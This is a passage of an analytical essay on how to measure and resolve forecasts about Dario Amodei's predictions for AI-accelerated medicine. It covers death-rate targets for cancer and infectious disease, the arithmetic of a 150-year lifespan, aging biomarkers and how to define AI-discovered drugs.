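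The phrase "all disease" is also a problem. *Every Cure* (2024), The Audacious Project's description of a nonprofit that looks for new uses for old drugs, reports about 18,500 recognized diseases, of which only about 4,000 have an FDA-approved treatment. Covering the rest within ten years would require approved treatments for about 1,450 more diseases a year. The number of diseases with an approved treatment would be a reasonable milestone for progress on rare diseases, but it gives a disease with fifty patients the same weight as heart disease, and most approved treatments are not cures.

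### A measure for each disease on Amodei's list

Amodei's list is easier to use because it treats diseases separately. The table gives one possible measure for each disease item. The thresholds are illustrative, since he gave a number only for cancer.

| Item | What to measure, and where | Possible threshold | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Death rate from infections, from WHO | 90% lower | Better delivery of old drugs also lowers it, and a pandemic raises it |
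| Cancer | Age-adjusted death rate, from the National Cancer Institute | 87% lower | Fewer smokers also lower it |
| Genetic disease | Share of babies born with a named disorder, from newborn screening programs | 90% lower | It misses people cured after birth |
| Alzheimer's | New cases at a given age, from long-running population studies | 50% lower | Prevention takes years to show, and new tests find more cases |
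| Other ailments | Age-adjusted death rate from heart disease, from the CDC | Twice the fall expected on the old trend | Many of these ailments disable people without killing them |
| Mental illness | Share of adults with depression, from a national survey | 50% lower | People's willingness to report symptoms changes |

For infectious disease, a 90% threshold leaves room for the stubborn strains that Amodei exempts, such as drug-resistant bacteria in hospitals. He also limited the prediction to "natural" infectious disease, which could cause a dispute. If a new virus killed millions during the ten years, the resolver would have to decide whether it came from nature or a laboratory, and scientists have argued for years about the origin of COVID-19. A question could avoid this problem by naming existing diseases in advance.

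Tracking progress against genetic disease requires at least two measures, because Amodei expects two separate advances. Better embryo screening would prevent most cases, and a safer descendant of CRISPR would cure most people who already have a disorder. The number of babies born with genetic disorders would track only the first advance, and it would also fall if more parents chose to end affected pregnancies, which requires no new biology. For cures, a writer could count the disorders for which the FDA has approved a one-time treatment.

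Alzheimer's disease is the hardest to judge within ten years. The brain changes begin many years before symptoms, so people would probably have to start a preventive drug early. If the FDA approved one in 2030 and doctors gave it to healthy 65-year-olds, most of the cases it prevented would have appeared after those people turned 75, in the 2040s or later. People who already had the disease would probably still have it, and the total number of patients could rise if better care helped them live longer. A trial that showed fewer early signs of disease in treated people would give an answer sooner, provided that those signs predict dementia.

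For other ailments, the target in the table is a faster fall than before. Amodei notes that deaths from heart disease have already dropped by more than half, so a question that required only a further fall would probably resolve yes without powerful AI. Diabetes and obesity would need their own measures, and a decision about whether managing the condition counts, because patients usually have to keep taking GLP-1 drugs to keep the benefit.

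The choice between cure and treatment also matters for mental illness. Amodei writes in a heading that most of it can probably be "cured", but explains underneath that conditions such as depression and schizophrenia can be "very effectively treated". A survey of current symptoms can't distinguish the two, because someone kept well by a daily pill gives the same answers as someone who is cured. If the target is cures, the survey should also record who is still in treatment.

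### Cancer, worked in full

Cancer has the best data of any item on the list, and Amodei gave both a trend and a target. He wrote that death rates had fallen about 2% a year "for the last few decades". After n years at that pace, the death rate is 0.98ⁿ times its starting level, so it would fall 87% in a century.

The death rate would have to fall by about 18% a year to fit a century of that progress into ten years, and by about 26% a year for a 95% cut. These figures assume that the faster fall starts immediately. If the first new treatments took three years to reach patients and the old trend continued until then, the death rate would have to fall by 24% a year over the remaining seven years for an 87% cut, and by 34% a year for a 95% cut.

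Official figures suggest that the trend is slower than 2%. American Cancer Society (2026) reports that the US cancer death rate fell by an average of 1.5% a year from 2014 to 2023. The ASCO Post, a cancer news outlet, gives the same rate for 2018 to 2022, down from an annual 2.1% before 2018. For 2018 to 2022, the National Cancer Institute gives 1.7% a year for men and 1.3% for women. Over the longer period that Amodei's phrase suggests, The ASCO Post reports a total fall of 34% between 1991 and 2023, or 1.3% a year. His 2% is closer to the fastest recent rate than to the average over the last few decades.

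The choice of trend changes what a century of progress means:

| Yearly fall on the old trend | Cut after 50 years | Cut after 100 years | Years to a 95% cut | Yearly fall needed to fit 100 years into 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Amodei) | 64% | 87% | 148 | 18% |
| 1.5% (2014–2023) | 53% | 78% | 198 | 14% |
| 1.3% (1991–2023) | 48% | 73% | About 230 | 12% |

A slower trend makes the compression claim easier to fulfill, because a century of progress then amounts to less. It also lengthens the time needed to reach the 95% target, which was already more than a century. The hundred years and the 95% in Amodei's cancer prediction therefore conflict more on the official figures than on his own.

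One way around this is to ask only for the size of the fall in the death rate and convert it into years of progress afterwards. If the death rate falls by a fraction f, and had been falling by a fraction r each year, the fall equals ln(1 − f) / ln(1 − r) years of ordinary progress. Halving the death rate in ten years would equal 34 years of progress if the old trend was 2% a year, 46 years at 1.5% and 53 years at 1.3%. Amodei predicted 50 to 100 years, so halving the rate would meet his prediction only on the 1.3% trend.

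*Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the past fall in cancer mortality largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, so not all of it came from medicine. Smoking fell from 42% of US adults in 1964 to 11% in 2023, according to CancerNetwork, but still accounts for about 183,000 of the 626,000 cancer deaths expected in 2026. If the remaining smokers quit, cancer deaths would fall a long way over the following decades without any new discovery. A strict test of biomedical progress would therefore leave out lung cancer or track it separately.

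The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Statistics* calls the age-adjusted death rate the best indicator of progress against cancer. The total number of deaths can rise even when that rate falls. The same page projects that cancer deaths worldwide will rise from 9.7 million in 2022 to 18.2 million in 2050. Much of that rise reflects a larger and older population, so it could happen even while treatment improved.

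Incidence, the rate of new cases, is less reliable because it depends on how much testing doctors do, and can change even when the disease itself has not become more or less common. In the 1990s, recorded cancer cases among American men rose sharply because a new blood test found many prostate cancers that had caused no symptoms. In 2020, the pandemic disrupted diagnosis, so the rate of new cancer cases was about 8% lower than in the surrounding years, according to the National Cancer Institute.

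Amodei's 95% reduction applies to cancer incidence as well as deaths, but the historical trend in incidence doesn't support it. The ASCO Post reports that incidence was stable among men from 2013 to 2021 and rose by 0.3% a year among women from 2003 to 2021. At those rates, incidence after a century would be unchanged among men and about 35% higher among women. Incidence could drop sharply if doctors learned to stop cancers before they formed, as Amodei hopes, but that would require a departure from the historical trend rather than an acceleration of it.

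Cancer survival rates have a similar weakness. The share of patients alive five years after diagnosis has reached 70% in the United States. But if a tumor is found two years earlier and the patient still dies on the same day, measured survival rises by two years while the death rate doesn't change.

### Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria

Infectious disease raises a different problem, because existing medicine could have saved many of the people who die from it. LEAP's mid-2026 median expert forecasts imply that yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall between 2023 and 2050 by 34% if AI progress is slow and by 80% if it is rapid. Superforecasters and members of the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid AI progress, but they expected a smaller difference between the two scenarios.

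According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and incomes are low. Several others thought AI could reduce deaths by reducing poverty. If they are right, an 80% fall in deaths could be weak evidence that AI had sped up biology.

The modeling study *The case for optimal investment in combating HIV, tuberculosis, and malaria* supports the view that delivery matters most. It estimates that the best use of available resources could save 23 million lives from 2027 to 2029. At the 2023 rate, the three diseases would kill about 7.5 million people over those three years, so most of the 23 million must be people existing programs would keep alive. A large cut in aid could therefore raise deaths by more than AI lowered them, and a resolver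 who looked only at total deaths would conclude that AI had failed.

New tools would still help. Metaculus' *Frontiers Disease Prevention Report 2026* (2026) notes that the only approved tuberculosis vaccine is more than a century old and offers limited protection to adolescents and adults, who spread most of the disease. Two newer vaccines are in development. Amodei argues that some inventions would also make delivery easier. A malaria vaccine that people took only once would be much simpler to distribute than treatment, which patients need each time they catch the disease. Releasing mosquitoes that can't carry malaria might need only a few central decisions.

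He expects perhaps half of AI's health benefits to reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. A fair test would separate this from his claim about discovery. Discovery could be judged by whether regulators have approved a tuberculosis vaccine that prevents, say, 80% of cases in adults, and delivery by how far tuberculosis deaths have fallen in the countries with the most cases. An approved vaccine with only a small fall in deaths would mean that the science had succeeded but delivery had failed.

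### An AI-developed cure before 2030

Some forecasters ask about a single cure instead of going disease by disease. Manifold's *The FDA will approve an AI developed cure* requires the FDA to approve, before 2030, a complete cure for a major illness that previously had none. The illness must affect at least a million people, rarely go away by itself, and either shorten life significantly or be extremely debilitating. The treatment must work more than 50% of the time. Patients may repeat it if the illness returns, but continuous treatment to manage the illness doesn't count. The drug company must also credit AI with key steps.

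These criteria are better than most, but they leave several gaps. They don't specify whether the million people must be in the United States, or how long patients must stay well, although a drug approved in 2029 might have only a year or two of follow-up. And the FDA judges whether a drug is safe and effective for a particular use, which is a lower standard than a complete cure, so the resolver would have to read the trial results.

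"No previous cure" could also exclude treatments that most people would count. The hepatitis C drugs of the 2010s clear the virus in nearly all patients within a few months, and are probably the best recent example of what the question is about. But an older treatment, interferon, had cleared the virus in some patients, so a strict resolver could have said that hepatitis C was already curable.

Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* showed traders giving the cure question a 53% chance in January 2025, and by December they gave it 55%. That looks much too high. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) reports that clinical trials take about a decade on average and that about 90% of drugs never complete them. With three years left, any drug that could win approval in time is almost certainly in human trials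 already. If each candidate had a 10% chance, about seven independent candidates would be needed for even odds of at least one approval. Each would have to be a potential complete cure for a major illness and far enough along to finish by 2029. Candidates in late trials have better odds than 10%, but complete cures are much rarer than ordinary approvals.

### A death rate for a world without disease

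The most ambitious question, Manifold's *Before What Year Will All Diseases and Aging be Effectively Cured?*, uses a single death rate threshold instead of a list of diseases. It treats disease and aging as cured when the US death rate in every five-year age group from 30 to 84 is at or below 0.05% a year (50 deaths per 100,000 people) for twelve months in a row. The rates come from CDC WONDER, the agency's online database of deaths. In 2022, the overall US rate was about 0.9%, ranging from 0.1% for people in their early thirties to more than 4% for people over 80. The oldest group's rate would have to fall about eightyfold.

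The question's author chose 0.05%, or 50 deaths per 100,000 people each year, on the assumption that accidents kill about 40 per 100,000 and would be the only cause of death left. This leaves room for just 10 other deaths per 100,000, but in 2022 suicide killed about 15 Americans per 100,000 and homicide another 7. The accident figure was also too low, since accidents killed about 227,000 Americans that year, or 68 per 100,000. Together, the three causes come to about 90 per 100,000, nearly twice the threshold, so the question would not resolve yes even if disease disappeared completely.

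If addiction and depression count as diseases, curing them could also prevent suicides and drug overdoses, which caused about 100,000 of the accidental deaths. Without those deaths, the remaining accidents and homicides would come to about 46 per 100,000, just under the limit. But that is an average, and the question requires every age group to pass. Fatal falls are much more common among people in their eighties, so the oldest group would pass only if a cure for aging also made people less likely to fall or better able to survive a fall.

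The threshold can also be wrong in the other direction. A country could meet it while arthritis, blindness and migraine remained widespread, because these conditions rarely kill anyone.

The forecasts on this question are not much use either. Manifold's *In What Year Will All Diseases and Aging be Effectively Cured?*, a reworded version, gives probabilities for ranges of years, and those before 2050 add up to 61%. Manifold's *Will All Diseases and Aging be Effectively Cured by 2050?* uses the same threshold, but traders gave it only 13% in August 2025. The first market had attracted 34 units of play money and the second more than 4,400, so the 13% probably deserves more weight. Even 13% seems high, because ending all disease might not be enough to meet the threshold.

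A Metaculus question avoids the fixed allowance for accidents by comparing causes of death. Forecasters predict the first year in which disease will cause less than half of all deaths and fewer than 1% of people will die. The 1% limit prevents a devastating war from meeting the condition. The median estimate from 32 forecasters was 2142, with a range from 2071 to beyond 2299. The Manifold question could also use causes of death, by counting only deaths that certificates attribute to disease. CDC WONDER already separates these from accidents, suicides and homicides.

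Metaculus also has a narrower question that counts years from the arrival of AI, as Amodei does. Its 14 forecasters expected that five years after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities, the death rate from infectious disease would be about 78 per 100,000 people. That is more than twice the combined worldwide death rate from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023, so these forecasters did not expect five years to be enough to end "nearly all" infectious disease.

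## Writing targets for longer life

Amodei predicted a human lifespan of 150 years, but he didn't specify whether that is an average or a maximum. He appeals to the trend in average life expectancy, but he also cites turtles that live for 200 years and drugs that increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. A gain of that size would take the longest human life on record from 122 years to between 153 and 184, but it would take average US life expectancy from 79 to between 99 and 119. A drug that worked as well in people as the best ones do in rats could therefore raise the maximum past 150 while leaving the average decades short of it.

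### Averages, records and healthy years

In news reports, "life expectancy" usually means period life expectancy, which is how long a newborn would live on average if today's death rates at every age stayed fixed. It can change quickly because it depends only on one year's deaths, and official figures are published fairly soon afterward. *What will the US life expectancy be in 2023?* (benjsmith, 2022) was a Metaculus question about one such figure. Forecasters estimated 77.6 years, the result was 78.4, and the question resolved in February 2025, 13 months after the year ended. A question about 2036 should therefore allow until at least early 2038.

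Cohort life expectancy is the average age at death of people born in the same year. It is the measure closest to the ordinary meaning of "lifespan", but it can't be known until nearly everyone in the group has died. The figure for babies born in 2036 won't be final until the next century, or the century after that if Amodei is right about longer lifespans. Until then, demographers can only project it, and their results depend on the method they use.

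Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days, holds the record for the longest life. Nobody alive is older than that, so nobody can turn 150 before 2054. Researchers at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine put the natural maximum at about 115, seven years less than Calment reached, and thought medicine was unlikely to extend it, according to Montefiore Einstein's *Maximum Human Lifespan Has Already Been Reached, Einstein Researchers Conclude* (2016). The statisticians Pearce and Raftery (2021) estimated an 89% chance that someone will reach 126 this century, but only a 3% chance for 132. Forecasters on Metaculus expect the record to be about 125 in 2050. The record is a poor measure of medical progress because it depends on one person.

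Healthspan, the number of years a person lives in good health, may matter more than any of these. Steven Kozlowski, an FDA chief scientist, argued this at a May 2026 meeting on aging drugs, summarized in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Affecting the Aging Trajectory* (2026). Healthspan could improve within a year if a treatment restored strength or memory, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Only healthspan and period life expectancy could change much within ten years.

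### Whether 150 is on the trend

At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that if you believe doubling the human lifespan would ordinarily take 100 years, it is "not at all crazy" to think AI could do it in 5 to 10, PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports. His prediction therefore depends on what another century of ordinary research would have achieved. He knows that earlier gains in lifespan came mostly from saving children, but he argues that scientists would probably have found some way to continue the trend, because smooth trends in anything complex are always the sum of very different components.

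A simplified example shows why childhood deaths affect life expectancy so much. Suppose a quarter of babies die at age 2 and the rest live to 60 on average. Life expectancy is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 60 = 45.5 years. If doctors save all the children, and they also live to 60 on average, life expectancy rises to 60, although adults live no longer than before. Only about 1% of Americans now die before adulthood, so saving all of them would add less than a year to US life expectancy.

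Gains in life expectancy have also slowed. *Trend breaks in life expectancy in the United States over 120 years* puts the average US gain at 3.80 years per decade before the 1950s and 1.61 afterwards, with similar breaks in other rich countries. The later pace would add about 16 years in a century, close to the 17 implied by the gains since 1946.

Gains in life expectancy by birth year have slowed too. In rich countries, people born in 1900 lived to 62 on average, and those born in 1938 will reach about 80, a gain of roughly 5.5 months per birth year. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the projected gain falls to 2.5 to 3.5 months per birth year, according to HealthDay. Even if adult survival improved twice as fast as predicted, gains would not return to their earlier pace. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* attributes the slowdown largely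 to the end of rapid progress in saving the very young.

Some evidence is on Amodei's side. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* notes that many people in the 1960s thought gains in longevity were over, shortly before better prevention and treatment of heart disease produced another large one. People have also outlived several supposed limits to human life. This history is a good reason to expect further gains, but it doesn't support a doubling. World life expectancy rose by about three months a year in the 20th century. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) extends that trend to 91 years in 2100. At the same rate, life expectancy would reach 150 in the 2330s.

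### How far death rates would have to fall

An adult's risk of dying within a year roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If death rates halved at every age, a 70-year-old would face the risk a 62-year-old faces today. People would reach each level of risk eight years later, so life expectancy would rise by about eight years. If death rates fall by a factor of k at every age, the gain is about 8 × log₂(k) years.

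Going from 79 to 95 adds 16 years and requires two halvings, or a fourfold cut. Going from 79 to 150 adds 71 years and requires almost nine halvings.

| US life expectancy | Gain from 79 | Cut in death rates at every age |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 6 years | 1.7-fold (41%) |
| 95 | 16 years | 4-fold (75%) |
| 100 | 21 years | 6-fold (84%) |
| 110 | 31 years | 15-fold (93%) |
| 150 | 71 years | About 470-fold (99.8%) |

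Curing diseases one at a time adds little to life expectancy. Cancer causes about a fifth of US deaths, so ending it would cut the overall death rate 1.25-fold and add about two and a half years. People saved from cancer in old age would soon face heart disease, stroke or dementia. IHME, a health research institute, forecasts that by 2050 US death rates will fall by 49% for the main form of heart disease and by 41% for stroke, but it expects life expectancy to rise only slightly, partly because of obesity. According to The Herald, even an average lifespan of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

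The eight-year rule is only an approximation. It implies that Americans in their early eighties are about 76 times as likely to die in a given year as those in their early thirties, but by the rates in the previous section they are closer to 40 times as likely. Accidents and overdoses, which kill many young adults, don't follow the rule, and medicine couldn't cut them 470-fold. If the death rate for people in their early eighties fell to a 470th of today's, about 9 in every 100,000 would die each year, far fewer than the 68 per 100,000 Americans who died in accidents in 2022.

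Slowing aging would be a more plausible route to a life expectancy of 150 than cutting death rates equally at every age. If people aged at half the present speed after 30, so that death rates doubled every 16 years, life expectancy would be about 115. To reach 150, they would have to age at a little under a third of the present speed.

The rule may also fail among the very old. A demographic study reported by KQED found that the risk of death appears to level off at extreme ages, though the cause is unknown. If death rates stopped rising at around 105, cutting them roughly thirtyfold might be enough for an average lifespan of 150. The figure of 470 is therefore very uncertain, but even a thirtyfold cut is far more than curing cancer and heart disease could achieve.

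Amodei's deadline makes the target even harder to meet. Suppose a treatment stopped aging in 2031 and everyone took it. In 2036 an 80-year-old would have the death rate of a 75-year-old, and period life expectancy would be only about five years higher, at 84. Life expectancy could reach 150 by then only if treatment made old people biologically young again. This is a good reason to take seriously Amodei's warning that lifespan might double without anyone being able to confirm it in time.

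### What forecasters expect

LEAP's median expert expects US period life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The rapid forecast is a gain of 16 of the 71 years needed to get from today's 79 to 150, over a period about six decades longer than Amodei's. The slow forecast is a gain of six years in 77, or about eight years in a century. At that slow rate, a century of progress in a decade would raise life expectancy to about 87, which would be extraordinary for ten years but far short of a doubling.

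Some of the gain might not require new science. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panelists pointed to Monaco and San Marino, where people already live longer, and argued that the United States could catch up. Many also expected people with higher incomes to benefit disproportionately. A question about the US average could therefore resolve yes because of better access to existing care, or no because an effective treatment was too expensive.

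Metaculus forecasters are much more hopeful. On a 2020 question, they gave a 58% chance that by 2067 medicine could lengthen healthy adults' lives by an average of 25 years or more. They also gave a 65% chance of a yes to *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?* (2024). If most Americans took a treatment that added 25 years, life expectancy would pass 100, so these forecasts are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those drawn to questions about longevity may be unusually optimistic about it.

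Amodei also suggests that a lifespan of 150 might bring "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year of remaining life for every year that passes. De Grey (2004) applied the term to extreme life extension in *Escape Velocity*. Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) requires a sustained rise in life expectancy of at least one year per year, and its 142 forecasters estimated 2054. The word "sustained" is essential, since fewer COVID-19 deaths alone raised US life expectancy by more than a year between 2021 and 2022.

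### The bet on a 150-year-old

In 2000 Steven Austad, a biologist who studies aging, suggested that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. Jay Olshansky, another expert on aging, disagreed, so they made a bet and each put $150 into an investment fund. Austad wins if someone born before 2001 reaches 150 by 1 January 2150. Otherwise Olshansky wins. The winner's heirs collect the money.

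The two men set unusually thorough terms for their bet. According to Newswise's *Scientists Bet $500 Million on Whose Aging Theory Will Prove Best*, three scientists will decide the outcome, first by checking three standard forms of identification, such as a birth certificate. If the documents are missing, the judges can use whatever methods exist by then to establish age. The 150-year-old must also have remained aware of his or her surroundings throughout life, which could be harder to prove than age. If a winner has no living heirs, the money goes to universities.

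In 2016 the men doubled their total stake to $600. The original $300 had grown to $1,275, and at that rate the fund could exceed $200 million by 2150, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150*. The president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science was to choose the judges, which is sensible because anyone named in 2016 would probably be dead by 2150.

Even apart from the wait, the bet is a weak test of the compression claim. Olshansky expects a major breakthrough in his own lifetime but thinks it will come too late for people born before 2001. He could therefore win even if AI had transformed medicine, and Austad could win because of a treatment invented in 2090.

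The probabilities are also inconsistent. About 1,600 forecasters gave a 30% chance in Metaculus' *Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?*, while traders gave 48% in Manifold's question of the same name. In Metaculus' *When will the first person reach 150 years of age?* (2024), 18 forecasters gave an estimate of 2134. Anyone who turns 150 in 2134 was born by 1984, so that estimate implies about even odds or better that Austad wins. The forecasters who gave the 30% are unlikely to be alive when the question is scored, but their estimate probably deserves the most weight because so many more people contributed to it.

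### Measures that could settle sooner

Amodei thinks the most important need may be reliable biomarkers of aging that are "non-Goodhart-able". Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it. An AI system searching for drugs that improve a biomarker might find some that do so without slowing aging.

The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. To validate one, researchers must show that it predicts illness or death, that it responds to treatments that work, and that changes in it match later changes in health. In August 2026, Raghav Sehgal and colleagues tested the second requirement by applying 16 clocks to 51 earlier treatment studies. Clocks built to predict people's age in years responded only sporadically, with one exception. Those built to predict mortality all responded and agreed with one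 another, according to Nexithon Technologies' *51 Trials, 16 Aging Clocks, and the $101M Measurement Gap* (2026). But gastric bypass surgery substantially improved a metabolic score without changing the readings of any of the general clocks.

That is encouraging for the mortality clocks, but it doesn't show that people whose clocks improve live longer. A disease can also affect the readings. Rentosertib, an AI-designed lung drug, changed the readings of six clocks based on blood proteins, but Griffin (2026), in *The Arising*, points out that healthier lungs could have changed the same proteins. Metaculus forecasters gave about a 17% chance that an FDA-approved treatment would reverse "biological age" by ten years before 2032. A question like this should name the clock in advance, or a company could report whichever one improved.

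Animal lifespans avoid this problem because researchers can count deaths. Mice live for two or three years, so a trial can finish well within Amodei's ten-year window. Rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, extends their lives, but some researchers doubt it will work as well in people, according to Scientific American. Dogs are more informative because they share human homes and many human diseases, but a full lifespan trial in dogs could take the whole ten years. Reaching a milestone in either species would be good evidence of progress in the laboratory but only weak evidence about human lifespan.

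David Allison, a researcher at Baylor College of Medicine, argued that large, short human trials could measure a drug's effect on deaths faster. In his rodent work, short studies of very large groups matched full lifespan studies well. The arithmetic above supports him if the effect is large. Suppose 4% of volunteers in their late seventies die each year, and a drug that makes them biologically eight years younger halves that rate. In a two-year trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, about 40 would die in the first group and 80 in the second, a difference too large to put down to chance. Detecting the effect of a drug that cut deaths by only 10% would require tens of thousands of people.

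XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million competition, measures function instead. To win, a team must restore muscle, cognitive and immune function by at least 10 years, with a goal of 20, with treatment lasting a year or less. XPRIZE's *20 Healthspan Finalist Teams Advance in the Race to Extend Healthy Aging* lists the trials for 2026 to 2029 and the award for 2030. Park's *Which Anti-Aging Ideas Actually Work?* (2026) reports that a 15-member panel picked the ten teams that won milestone awards. The University of Utah will analyze the trial data independently.

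This makes the prize one of the easiest longevity milestones to resolve, although its rules have changed. XPRIZE's early guidelines covered people aged 65–80 and set awards of $61 million for restoring 10 years of function, $71 million for 15 and $81 million for 20. The Buck Institute gave the age range as 50–80 at the semifinal stage, and it is now 50–90. Ten years of decline is usually a smaller loss of function at 50 than at 80, so a question should specify which version of the rules applies. A one-year trial also can't establish whether the improvement lasts.

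A question about whether a drug has been approved to treat aging would be simple to resolve, but it might resolve "no" even if a drug that treats aging existed. The FDA has never approved a treatment for aging itself and has no established route to approve one, so companies first seek approval for a particular disease. In January 2026, for example, the FDA cleared human trials of ER-100, a cell-reprogramming therapy with the implicit goal of reversing aging. Contrary Research (2026) reports that the trials will test it on optic nerve diseases.

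## Deciding which drugs count as discovered by AI

The FDA publishes a list of the new drugs it approves each year, which makes approvals one of the easiest medical milestones to count. But its approval records don't show whether anyone used AI to find a drug, and the agency applies the same standard whether a chemist or a neural network proposed the molecule. Anyone who wants to count AI-discovered drugs therefore has to define the term.

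The definition used can change which drug counts as furthest along. In autumn 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill under FDA review, as the closest to approval. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) called rentosertib, a lung drug that had only just entered Phase 3, the furthest-advanced case. Both reported that no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval. Even that is debatable, because in 2022 the FDA approved baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, a use an AI company had suggested two years earlier.

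### What AI can contribute

AI can help at almost every step of a drug's development. A review by Zhang and Wu covers ten areas, from choosing targets to monitoring drugs after they go on sale. Most arguments over whether a drug counts as discovered by AI concern a few of these areas.

Work on a new drug often starts with a target, usually a protein whose activity helps cause the disease. AI can search genetic data, tissue samples and published papers for proteins that nobody had connected with the disease. A good new target can lead to the first treatment for an illness, but someone still has to find a molecule that acts on the target.

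AI can also design the molecule. A generative model trained on known chemical structures produces new ones that should bind to the target. Chemists make and test the most promising ones, and the results help guide the next round.

A more modest use is to screen or rank compounds. Software scores thousands of candidates by how well they are likely to bind, so chemists have to make only a few. Companies did this long before the current wave of AI. BiopharmaTrend's *Beyond Legacy Tools* asks what separates modern AI from a strong computational tool such as AutoDock, a 36-year-old program that fits molecules into a protein's pocket and scores the fit. If all such programs count as AI, a large share of the drugs approved in recent decades might qualify as discovered by AI.

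AI can search for evidence that a drug developed for one disease might work against another. This kind of discovery requires no new molecule, and since doctors already know a lot about the drug's safety, it can reach new patients quickly.

Finally, AI can help plan trials, for example by choosing which patients to enroll. Few people would call this discovery, but it could matter more to Amodei's claim than a better way of designing molecules, because trials take up most of the time between an idea and an approval.

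### Four drugs and how AI helped

**Zasocitinib** blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation and already known as a drug target. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the compound and sold it to Takeda, a Japanese drug company. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and identified zasocitinib in 2020.

The scientific paper on the discovery, *Discovery of a Potent and Selective Tyrosine Kinase 2 Inhibitor* (Leit, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023), credits physics-based software. Its abstract describes a "computationally enabled design strategy" and singles out FEP+, a program that calculates how tightly a molecule will bind, but never mentions AI. To compare two similar molecules, software of this type simulates one gradually turning into the other, both inside the protein and in water, and works out the difference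 in energy. The calculation relies mainly on equations for the forces between atoms, whereas machine learning finds patterns in data. *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, a case study by Schrödinger, which makes FEP+, also lists two programs for fitting molecules into proteins and a platform for sharing data among the project's chemists.

Rentosertib has the strongest claim to being discovered by AI. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the paper on its Phase 2 trial credits generative AI with both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. One of the lead investigators says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Insilico had done this work by February 2021, when it announced that it had a candidate ready for safety tests.

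**GB-0895** is an antibody for severe asthma from Generate Biomedicines. It blocks TSLP, a protein that an approved asthma drug already targets, so AI didn't find the target. Generate says it "optimized" the antibody using AI to bind very tightly to TSLP, bind to little else and stay in the body longer. The company is testing it as an injection every six months, whereas patients take the existing drug every four weeks. If GB-0895 works, the optimization could matter a great deal to patients.

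Baricitinib was already on sale for rheumatoid arthritis when COVID-19 appeared. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, a British company, suggested in print that it might also help people with the new disease. To find approved drugs that might block the virus from entering cells, they had searched the company's knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, proteins and diseases that software had partly extracted from scientific papers. Baricitinib was one candidate, and it also reduced inflammation. Its maker, Eli Lilly, then tested it in COVID-19 patients. AI helped find this new use for baricitinib but had no part in finding the molecule.

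### LEAP's definition

LEAP asked its panel what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them in 2027, 2030 and 2040. "Recently approved" means the FDA approved the drug in the year in question or the year before. Murphy and colleagues count a drug as AI-discovered only if AI played a significant part in its development and the work is of a kind that "would likely not have occurred without post-2022 AI capabilities".

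To resolve the question, staff at the Forecasting Research Institute will go through the FDA's list of new drugs and look for a significant use of AI in each company's account of the discovery. If they can't decide with confidence, they will consult at least five experts from outside the panel, and the drug will count if a majority agree that the use of AI was significant. The researchers concede that companies don't fully disclose how they find drugs, so the staff could miss some AI-discovered drugs.

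The definition requires difficult judgments about how much AI is "significant" and whether the process would have happened without recent AI. The second test can exclude drugs that plainly depended on AI. If a company designed a molecule in 2025 with a type of generative model that already existed in 2019, the drug would fail because the process could have occurred without post-2022 capabilities. Elsewhere, the same paper describes the question as covering drugs discovered with AI methods "available after 2022". The drug might pass under this wording, since the older model was still available after 2022.

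The panelists seem to have used different definitions. The question as printed in the paper refers to significant use of AI "as we defined above", but no definition appears above it, and the post-2022 wording comes later, with the results. Panelists may have seen a fuller version, but their comments suggest that many were unsure of the definition. Most of those with high forecasts interpreted "AI-discovered" broadly. One of them assumed that earlier machine learning would count, because the background material cited a count of AI drugs by Boston Consulting Group. One panelist with a low forecast asked whether older statistical methods, such as random forests, were AI.

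The survey's background material reports BCG's finding that 67 AI-discovered molecules were in trials in December 2023, 24 of which had completed Phase 1. Phase 1 takes 2.3 years on average, so companies must have designed most of those 24 before 2022. A strict resolver would probably reject nearly all the drugs in that material.

In the same material, the average time from the start of Phase 1 to approval is 10.5 years. Suppose a company began using new AI methods in January 2023 and had a candidate ready for human trials eighteen months later. At the average pace, the FDA would approve the drug in January 2035. Under the strict definition, the answers for 2027 and 2030 should therefore be close to zero unless trials become much faster.

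The median expert nevertheless forecast 1.6% of sales for 2027 and 5% for 2030. A looser definition would explain these numbers more easily than faster trials would, though some panelists expected those too. For 2040, the median forecast was 25% among experts, 45% among superforecasters and 15% among the public. These gaps may partly reflect different ideas of which drugs count, as well as different expectations about AI.

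### Manifold's stricter test

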